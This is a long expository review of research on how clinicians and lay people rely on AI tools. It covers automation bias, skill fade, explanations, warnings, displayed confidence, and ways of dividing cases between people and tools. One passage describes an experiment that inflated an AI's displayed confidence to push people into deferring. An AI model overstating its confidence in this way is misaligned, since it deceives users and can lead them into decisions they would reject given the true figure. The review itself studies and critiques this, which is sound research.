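Other experiments suggest that people's reliance on a tool changes only slowly with its accuracy. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) draws on three experiments in which 3,502 members of the public used a tool to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. In one of them, by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with the tool about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. Tajima's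 model multiplies reliance by the tool's error rate to predict how often errors get through. With these figures, that would fall from 30% of cases to about 4%.

This is far from the change needed to cancel out an improvement. In the earlier example, the share of wrong outputs that people accept would have to rise from 40% to 80%. But Tajima's source data come from lay people doing an unfamiliar task for a short time, and measure agreement with all outputs, right and wrong. They can't show what a radiologist does after two years with a tool that has rarely been wrong.

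Checking less may also be sensible. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects. As the AI improves, the worker puts less effort into each one and completes more of them. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, better AI always increases the total number of successes. If the worker overrates the AI, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI reduces the total. If they underrate it, they still benefit, but more slowly.

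The paper is purely theoretical, but it suggests checking whether people's beliefs about a tool are accurate and whether they use the time they save well. A nurse who checks fewer of a tool's outputs and spends the time with patients may do more good overall. If the hospital responds by cutting staff, nurses check less but have no extra time for patients.

In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users said they deliberately adjusted how much they checked the AI's work according to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist, an error that "snapped me out of it". A highly accurate tool provides few such reminders. Interviews can show how people explain their checking, but not whether they check the right things.

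### Predictions that help and harm the same nurses

People can also miss errors while trying hard to find them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) is the researchers' own account of an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Depending on the experimental condition, the screen showed no AI output, a predicted probability of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

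The researchers measured how well participants' ratings of concern distinguished emergencies from other cases. Performance rose by 53 to 67% with the most accurate predictions and fell by 96 to 120% with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% would mean the ratings no longer distinguished the two groups, and a larger fall means participants were more concerned about patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

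According to Ohio State University, neither the nurses nor the AI was better in every case, and the AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy when working alone. Nurses could have corrected the AI in those cases, but they tended to go along with its misleading predictions. The researchers conclude that the predictions changed how nurses assessed the patients, and that nurses could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They do not think the nurses were making less effort or had chosen to leave the decision to the AI.

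If that is right, paying nurses more for accuracy or telling them to concentrate would achieve little, and how well nurses and the tool perform together would depend heavily on how often the tool is right. As a rough illustration, suppose that every prediction were either very accurate, improving performance by 60%, or very misleading, reducing it by 108%. The tool would then help on average if more than about 64% of its predictions were accurate, and the average benefit would grow as that share rose.

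The nursing study's average results therefore support the argument for accuracy. But a better average doesn't protect a patient whose prediction is badly wrong, and the nurse might have assessed that patient correctly without the tool. For this reason, the researchers recommend testing people and tools together on cases where the tool does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results separately.

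### Skills that fade without use

A tool that improves decisions today may leave people less able to correct it later. Bainbridge made this point about plant operators in 1983, and *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a simple model of it. In this model, people lose skill in the cases they leave to the tool. They gain skill when they work on a case themselves and the tool gets it wrong. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on at least this share of cases:

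*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the tool's error rate, *γ* is how fast skill fades and *φ* is how fast people learn from the tool's errors. If *γ* and *φ* are equal, people have to work on 91% of cases themselves when the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and 98% when it is wrong 2% of the time. A more accurate tool therefore requires people to do more of the work without relying on it, which weakens the case for buying it.

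This conclusion, the model's main result, depends on the assumption that people learn nothing when the tool is right. *The Institutional Window* also considers what happens if checking a correct output builds skill. If it builds as much skill as catching an error does, the required share is 50% in this example, however accurate the tool is. If it builds half as much, the share is about 65% and hardly changes as the tool improves. How much a doctor learns from confirming a correct answer probably depends on whether they examine the case first or only glance at the output.

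The best-known clinical evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. After centres started using AI, their endoscopists found precancerous growths less often in colonoscopies done without it. The study compared the periods before and after AI was introduced, without randomisation, so changes in the patients or in the endoscopists' workload could also explain the decline.

The harm from lost skill depends on how often people work without the tool. If a doctor's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and the tool is unavailable in 5% of cases, the doctor makes only one more mistake in every 200 cases. A modest improvement in the tool would outweigh that. The loss could be greater in the other 95% of cases if the doctor has also become worse at recognising the tool's errors.

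## Explanations, warnings and judging before seeing the advice

In the intensive-care experiment, nurses went along with misleading predictions even when the screen showed data that contradicted them. Designers have tried to prevent this by giving reasons for the prediction, asking people for their own judgement before showing the prediction, warning about doubtful output or displaying the prediction's confidence level.

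In the earlier example of a redesigned screen, accuracy rose because people trusted the tool more, although they were no better at judging its output. A good test of these remedies therefore has to report results separately for when the tool is right and when it is wrong.

### Explanations

In principle, an expert can check a recommendation that comes with reasons. If a tool recommends a drug because of a high cholesterol reading, a doctor can look up the reading. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this with 257 medical students in Wuhan in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025). Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 points among five possible drugs, according to how likely they thought each was to be right. The student then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, with or without its reasons, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. In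 a separate test beforehand, the students answered 62% of similar questions correctly.

The table shows the average share of points that students finally gave to the correct drug.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The net effect is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, a gain of about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise the average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the same paper, gives effects of +4.3 and −4.6, which would make the net gain about 1.9 points.

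We would expect this result if explanations simply made students trust the AI more, though Khanna and colleagues call it a paradox. They argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so students who take fluency as a sign of accuracy will be misled. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers, even when the AI was wrong.

The paper also concludes that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Explanations increased the size of students' revisions after both right and wrong advice, but the increase was nearly three times as large after wrong advice. This comparison is weak evidence of worse judgement, because students had usually given the right drug many of their points before they saw any advice, which left them less room to revise towards it.

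A larger experiment found a similar pattern among members of the public. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly varied what people saw alongside the AI's prediction. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

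| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The harm was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain in every row, so the explanations seem to have changed how much people deferred to the AI but not how well they chose when to do so. Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six.

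An explanation can mislead even when everything in it is true. In one case, the AI mistakenly labelled a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and the language model's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist would know that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, but a lay person would probably take the asymmetry as proof of melanoma.

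*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for chest X-ray predictions, found that correct explanations misled users into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and that explanations with many errors made users' decisions worse when it was right. Explanations helped when they were correct for correct predictions and incorrect for incorrect ones. A tool that gave visibly poor reasons for its bad predictions would therefore be easier to supervise than one that always sounded convincing.

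### Explanations for experts

Experts should be better at checking the reasons. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph from a long list of possibilities. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong suggestions did not make the physicians less accurate, and that the physicians did best when they saw only the prediction.

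Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not have fallen far even if they had accepted all the wrong advice. The AI raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, mostly by supplying correct diagnoses they hadn't made. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these physicians didn't need an explanation to accept good advice than that they could spot bad advice.

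Explanations helped specialists in another experiment. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists' average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7% with an explanation as well. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The average gain is statistically significant, but the dermatologists could have achieved it by catching more of the AI's errors or by accepting more of its correct answers.

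Among the Wuhan students, explanations were least useful to those who were good at the task but unsure of themselves. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced the share of points these students gave to the right drug from 22.4% to 10.0%. This nearly cancelled out their gains from explanations when the AI was right.

Khanna and colleagues therefore suggest giving explanations only to weaker students, but by the paper's own figures it would be better to explain to everyone. The paper estimates a gain of 4.7 points from explaining only to weaker students and 3.3 from explaining to everyone, but the 4.7 is an average over the weaker half alone. Averaged over all the students, that gain is about 2.3 points.

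### Judging first

Someone who sees a tool's answer before examining a case may look mainly for evidence that fits it. *Cognitive forcing* makes people think about a case themselves before they can rely on the advice. The simplest method is to have them record their own judgement first. The tool's output then becomes a second opinion, and any disagreement is obvious. People also practise on every case, which should slow the loss of skill.

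Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge each image before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its suggestion first. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes that version in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

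But people who defer less also reject more correct advice. That would be the worse mistake for physicians who were right 11.5% of the time on their own and used an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

Recording a judgement before seeing the advice can also be weak protection against wrong advice. In Wuhan, every student divided the points once before seeing the AI's advice. Students who had first given the most points to the right drug gave it an average of only 35.7% of the points after seeing wrong advice without an explanation, and 21.3% after seeing wrong advice with one. Since everyone judged first, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without that step.

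Judging first also suits some tools better than others. A radiologist has to read the X-ray anyway, so the hospital can hold back the AI's prediction until the radiologist has finished. But a sepsis alert is meant to draw a nurse's attention to a patient the nurse isn't currently assessing. The nurse can't record a judgement of every patient every 15 minutes in order to judge before the software does.

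### A tool that stops working

The hardest test of judging before seeing the advice comes from a trial in which the tool gradually failed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

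Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before hearing the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second group to catch more errors.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Because the AI was always wrong in that block and the only choices were normal and abnormal, every switch to its answer replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The physicians who judged first were as accurate in their initial judgements in the last block as in earlier ones, so their final accuracy fell only because they changed their answers.

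The trial is good evidence that judging first doesn't reliably protect people from a failing tool, but it doesn't establish that judging first does harm. The two groups' results differed significantly in how they changed across the four blocks, but the gap in the last block is imprecise. Given the reported spread of scores and only 24 people in each group, the true gap could be anything from about 27 points to slightly below zero. The groups were about equally accurate overall, which suggests that those who judged first did slightly better in the earlier blocks.

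The physicians' deference was partly reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the physician should expect the AI to be right about 86% of the time, so a single disagreement is a poor reason to doubt it.

A run of disagreements is a much better reason to doubt the AI. The same physician would disagree about twice in ten recordings with an AI that was 96% accurate, but about eight times in ten with one that was always wrong. Those who judged first could have seen this in their own answers. Yet only three people in each group mentioned a decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 8 of the 24 who had judged first said it had become less reliable, compared with 10 of the 24 who had seen the AI's advice first.

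Schlicker and colleagues found that the physicians who judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. The physicians may have taken their growing disagreement with the AI as evidence that they were wrong. The researchers suggest that the 96% accuracy figure encouraged this, which is a risk with any accuracy figure that people read once and never see updated.

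### Warnings about particular cases

Telling doctors that a tool is right 96% of the time gives them the same information about every output, so it can only change how much they trust the tool overall. A warning that appears only on some outputs can direct them to likely errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi's team, tested both kinds of information together. The team's earlier trial had found that physicians with AI training scored worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. In the 2026 trial, 72 physicians who had also trained in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. They randomly selected some physicians to see the model's accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy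 rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the difference in those cases was about 15 points. But some of it may have come from physicians trusting sound recommendations more after seeing a favourable rating. The overall score doesn't separate these two effects or show how much each cue contributed. The general accuracy figure was the same for every case, though, so any improvement in telling right advice from wrong presumably came from the ratings.

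The trial's title calls the cues a "nudge", but the ratings also gave physicians new evidence, a second opinion from three other models. That evidence is useful only if the other models don't make the same mistake. Here the researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. When ChatGPT gets a hard case wrong by itself, models trained on similar data may also get it wrong, and the traffic light would then reassure the physician. Such ratings therefore probably help less in ordinary use.

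Warnings about errors have the same base-rate problem as sepsis alerts. Suppose a warning appears on 70% of a tool's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Tool accuracy | Wrong outputs with a warning | Right outputs with a warning | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 98% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

As a tool becomes more accurate, the same system for warning about its errors becomes less believable, because more of the warnings are false alarms. If staff respond to these warnings as they do to other alerts that are usually false, they will start to dismiss them, even though the few errors that remain may be just as dangerous.

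In this trial, trained physicians still made mistakes that better information could prevent. Like the earlier trial, it can't show how much training helps.

### Displayed confidence

Many tools attach a confidence score to each answer. A well-calibrated score can help people decide when to defer to the tool, if it varies enough between cases.

A language model's confidence doesn't always indicate whether it is right. In the comparison described earlier, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above 85%, but this rule would hardly separate good advice from bad, because their AI was right in 74.4% of those cases, compared with 73.4% overall.

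Their experiment also compared two ways of presenting advice. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. The table gives the average share of points on the correct drug.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug, no explanation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
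| Probabilities, no explanation | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Probabilities, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Probabilities shown without explanations made students more cautious. They did worse when the AI was right and better when it was wrong, so their overall performance barely changed. Some of the improvement when the AI was wrong may have come from seeing a second drug, which was presumably sometimes correct.

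Khanna and colleagues argue that combining probabilities with explanations backfires, because when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if it gave probabilities and by 3.1 points if it named one drug. But these estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. When the AI was wrong, students who saw explanations with probabilities still gave the correct drug more points than students who saw explanations with one named drug.

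If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating the tool's confidence might correct this. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou. Online participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two cities a landmark was in, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. For about half the participants, the researchers overstated the AI's confidence, for example by showing 80% instead of 70%.

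Participants who saw the exaggerated figures were about 2 to 6% more accurate, depending on the task. They tended to ignore advice given with 60 to 70% confidence and to change their answers when the figure was 80 to 90%. Following the AI more often helped because it was better than they were at these tasks, but it also led them to accept some wrong answers. The researchers later found the same effect among people in the United Kingdom.

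Exaggerating a tool's confidence adds no information about which answers are right. It works by getting people to defer more, so it helps only while the tool is more accurate than they are. Suppose a person and a tool disagree on 100 two-answer questions, and the tool is 70% confident in each answer and right on 70. A person who sees the honest 70% and keeps their own answers gets 30 right, while one who sees an exaggerated 80% and follows the tool gets 70 right. If the tool deteriorates and is right on only 40, but still displays 80%, a person who follows it gets 40 right and one who ignores it gets 60.

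The exaggeration also misleads people who need the true figure. Suppose a surgeon operates only when the chance of cancer is above 75%. If a patient's real chance is 70% but the screen shows 80%, the surgeon will operate. The advice might be right more often than the surgeon's judgement, but by the surgeon's standard this operation would still do more expected harm than good. People who discovered the exaggeration could reasonably distrust every later figure.

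Zou accepts that an overconfident AI could persuade people to make mistakes, but points out that well-calibrated advice can't prevent errors if people ignore it. He and his colleagues recommend exaggerating the AI's confidence only under certain conditions, and only when the AI works with a person. Their argument addresses concerns about average accuracy better than concerns about deception. A hospital could instead show staff how often they had rejected correct advice, which might reduce under-reliance without giving them a false number.

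### More trust or better judgement

On-screen information can help people tell right output from wrong only if it differs between the two. Of the remedies tested here, warnings about individual cases seem most likely to meet this condition, although the evidence so far is one trial with planted errors. Explanations written by language models mostly increase trust, because they are about as persuasive when the model is wrong as when it is right. Exaggerated confidence also increases trust, by design. Judging before seeing the advice lets people notice when they disagree with the tool, but the evidence that this can reduce deference is clearer than the evidence that it helps people choose which disagreements to act on.

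Changing overall trust can still be worthwhile. Lay people looking at moles did better with written explanations because the AI was more accurate than they were, and a hospital whose staff ignore a good tool might benefit in the same way. But the right amount of trust depends on the tool's current accuracy. If the tool becomes less accurate, the hospital has to reverse the change, and the heart-sound trial suggests that the people using the tool may not notice the decline.

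## Dividing cases between people and tools

With on-screen remedies, a person still has to decide what to do with the tool's output in every case. If people can't reliably tell good advice from bad, a hospital could instead decide in advance which cases go to the tool, which go to a person and which need both.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read and a tool that estimates the probability of disease for each. The hospital could organise the work in at least four ways.

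1. *Selective automation.* The tool scores every scan. If the score is very low or very high, the tool's answer becomes the decision. A radiologist reads the remaining scans, with or without seeing the score.
2. *Independent judgement with a tie-break.* A radiologist reads every scan without seeing the tool's answer. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second radiologist, who hasn't seen the tool's answer either, settles the matter.
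3. *After-the-fact checking.* A radiologist reads the scan and records a decision. An alert appears only if the radiologist has called the scan normal and the tool rates it as highly suspicious. The radiologist then looks again and either keeps or changes the decision.
4. *Selective display.* A radiologist decides every case, but sees the tool's prediction only when it falls in a range where past data suggest that it helps.

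### Assigning cases by expected cost

In the radiology experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should read which chest X-rays. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI, and chose the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = (cost of a miss × expected errors) + cost of staff time

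They counted a false alarm as about half a miss, the ratio implied by the radiologists' treatment decisions. A radiologist's reading cost $10 and the AI's cost nothing. The table applies the rule to two patients, using invented error rates and a cost of $1,000 for a miss.

| AI's prediction | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 | 0.03 × $1,000 + $10 = $40 | 0.025 × $1,000 + $10 = $35 |
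| 40% | 0.30 × $1,000 = $300 | 0.20 × $1,000 + $10 = $210 | 0.23 × $1,000 + $10 = $240 |

The AI should decide the case with the 2% prediction, and the radiologist should decide the other without help. If a miss cost only $50, using the AI would be cheapest for both patients, because the radiologist's fee would exceed the savings from avoiding errors.

With the real data on cloudy areas in the lungs, the rule gave almost every case to the AI when a miss cost less than $100. When a miss was extremely costly, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. An ideal reasoner would have worked with the AI much more often, so this result reflects how radiologists used the predictions as well as how informative the predictions were.

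In the same data, selective display looks like a second-best option. Predictions close to zero helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better in those cases. Hiding the other predictions therefore makes most sense where a person has to make every decision.

The analysis covers one finding at a time, which probably overstates the savings. If the AI rules out cloudy lungs but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for other problems, the hospital saves little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

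### The fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used results from one group of people to decide how to divide cases between people and AI, then tested that division on another group. Members of the public, who could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates.

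In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability that each was true. The researchers used these judgments to measure how often people were right at each probability. The AI's accuracy follows from the probability it gives, since statements it rates 80% likely to be true will be true 80% of the time. The AI should decide the cases where it would be right more often than people who can see its prediction.

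People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying the AI.

The data support Moehring's explanation that the fact-checkers were overconfident, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting the weight people gave to the AI's evidence. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance, but this seems to have barely reduced the quality of their own information.

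In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements. The table also includes results for the AI deciding every case alone, which the researchers could calculate without a test.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
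| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The researchers recommend the last arrangement, in which the AI decides whenever its probability is below 33% or above 69%. Showing people the probability in the remaining cases made no significant difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the division itself. The first-stage data had predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within 1.6 points. An organisation with similar records could therefore compare many possible divisions without running a trial of each.

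Uncertain predictions harmed the radiologists but not the fact-checkers. This is probably because the fact-checkers' evidence overlapped less with the AI's, so they had less to double-count. They could look things up, while GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training. The radiologists, by contrast, were reading the same image as their AI.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated the effect of using a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best division would leave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat Sol alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's accuracy alone. These estimates assume people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They also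 concern lay people, and specialists with knowledge the model lacks might still add more.

### Independent judgement with a tie-break

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared giving people an AI's advice with having them judge independently of it, using ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They took judgements that people had made without AI and formed every pair of people for each case. If the first person agreed with the AI, that answer stood. Otherwise, the second person's answer decided the case. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

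The two methods differ in how they settle disagreements. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people who saw the advice adopted it only 34% of the time. A second person who hadn't seen the advice agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

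The earlier example, in which a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and a tool in 90, shows how these rates add up. Each total includes the 72 cases in which both are right from the start.

| How they settle disagreements | Correct when the tool is right (of 18) | Correct when the doctor is right (of 8) | Total correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor sees the advice and decides | 6.1 | 6.4 | 84.5 |
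| A second doctor breaks the tie | 12.8 | 3.8 | 88.5 |
| They always follow the tool | 18 | 0 | 90 |

The tie-break is more accurate than advice here, but not more accurate than the tool alone. If the second doctor were also right 80% of the time and made mistakes unrelated to the others', the total would be 92.8. The observed rates are lower, probably because people tend to find the same cases difficult.

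The tie-break also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues did not give the advice arrangement the same extra labour, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements independent. Their second person was also judging an ordinary case, whereas a doctor called in to break a tie would know the case was disputed.

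Compared with getting AI advice, people did 5.6 to 17 points better when a high performer broke ties, but 1 to 3.3 points worse when a low performer did. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this job to senior staff, who would then see only the disputed cases.

### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening programmes in several European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, so they can give one reader's work to a tool and still have a person look at every image. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomised 105,934 women to this kind of arrangement or to standard double reading. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

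*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a ratio of up to 1.20, so screening with AI met their standard for being no worse, but the trial did not establish that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

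According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. These extra cancers account for most of the gain in sensitivity, which would have reached 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but this is less of a concern because the gain appeared in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they began.

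MASAI is good evidence that a tool can decide how many people read a scan. The trial can't show what would happen if no one read the scan, or how much of the benefit came from the detection support.

The largest test of after-the-fact checking was in Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women, including 260,739 for whom at least one radiologist used an AI system. The system labelled some examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they had judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, and showed them where to look.

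The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations, fewer than one in 100. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these and recalled 541 women for further tests, of whom 204 had cancer. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with a base rate of 6 in 1,000. Each alert came just after the radiologist had looked at the image, when they could check it again. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second reader might have caught some of them.

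Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. The study was not randomised, and some radiologists used the AI system for examinations labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this, and their result held in several further checks. MASAI's comparison is still more reliable because it was randomised.

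An AI check after both radiologists have finished finds fewer cancers for the work involved. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), an AI assessed the mammograms of 15,356 women independently of two radiologists. The radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI found 10 more that both had missed. To find those 10, staff had to discuss 861 more cases and recall 149 more women. The radiologists had already found the more obvious cancers. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that tends to be less aggressive.

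### Confident errors

If no one reads the cases a tool rates with high confidence, its mistakes in those cases will be missed. The AI in the study by Lehnen and colleagues missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. It gave one of these only 2 out of 10, but one of the two radiologists spotted it.

Such errors can be too rare to change the average. In the German safety-net study, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the AI had labelled normal, or about one in 5,800. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no one had read those examinations, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the control group and 15% fewer recalls, with 56.7% fewer examinations to read. This is a strong case for automating those readings, but the count of 45 leaves out any cancers that the radiologists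 also missed.

Spot checks would be slow to detect a rise in the error rate. If staff reread a random 1% of the normal examinations, they would look at about 2,600 images and expect to find less than one cancer. A programme would also need to track interval cancers, which takes years.

A threshold that was safe when the hospital chose it may also become unsafe later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites, without yet using it to make decisions, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the data differed from earlier data. With selective automation, a similar shift could cause many more cases to skip human review before anyone noticed.

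The cases counted as "confident" can also include many that the AI gets wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, the best division let the AI decide statements on which it was 70% confident, although it would be wrong about three in ten of them. Under this rule, the AI decides whenever people would do worse. That is reasonable for the average statement, but a hospital might want a much stricter limit before letting a tool dismiss a possible cancer.

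### Harder cases and less practice

Selective automation leaves people with a different mix of cases. In the German study, 6.2 women per 1,000 had a cancer detected, but the rate among examinations that the AI did not label normal was about 14 per 1,000. The higher rate should help radiologists, because people are poor at watching for rare events. But these examinations also took longer to read, at an average of 67 seconds each, compared with 39 seconds for those labelled normal. In the AI group, removing the 59% of examinations labelled normal would have saved only about 46% of reading time. Cutting staff in proportion to the number of cases would leave the remaining radiologists short of time.

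People also need to know that the mix of cases they see has changed. In the fact-checking experiment, about 65% of all statements were true, but in the condition where people could not see the AI's probability, only 57% of the statements left to them were true. The researchers told participants this figure. A radiologist who still expected the old proportion of normal scans would be too ready to call a scan normal.

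People could lose skill if they stop working on the clear cases, and trainees may need those cases to learn what normal looks like. Independent judgement and after-the-fact checking avoid much of this problem, because a person still judges every case before seeing the tool's answer. This advantage is plausible but untested, since none of these studies measured skill over several years.

### Responsibility and the claim to a human judge

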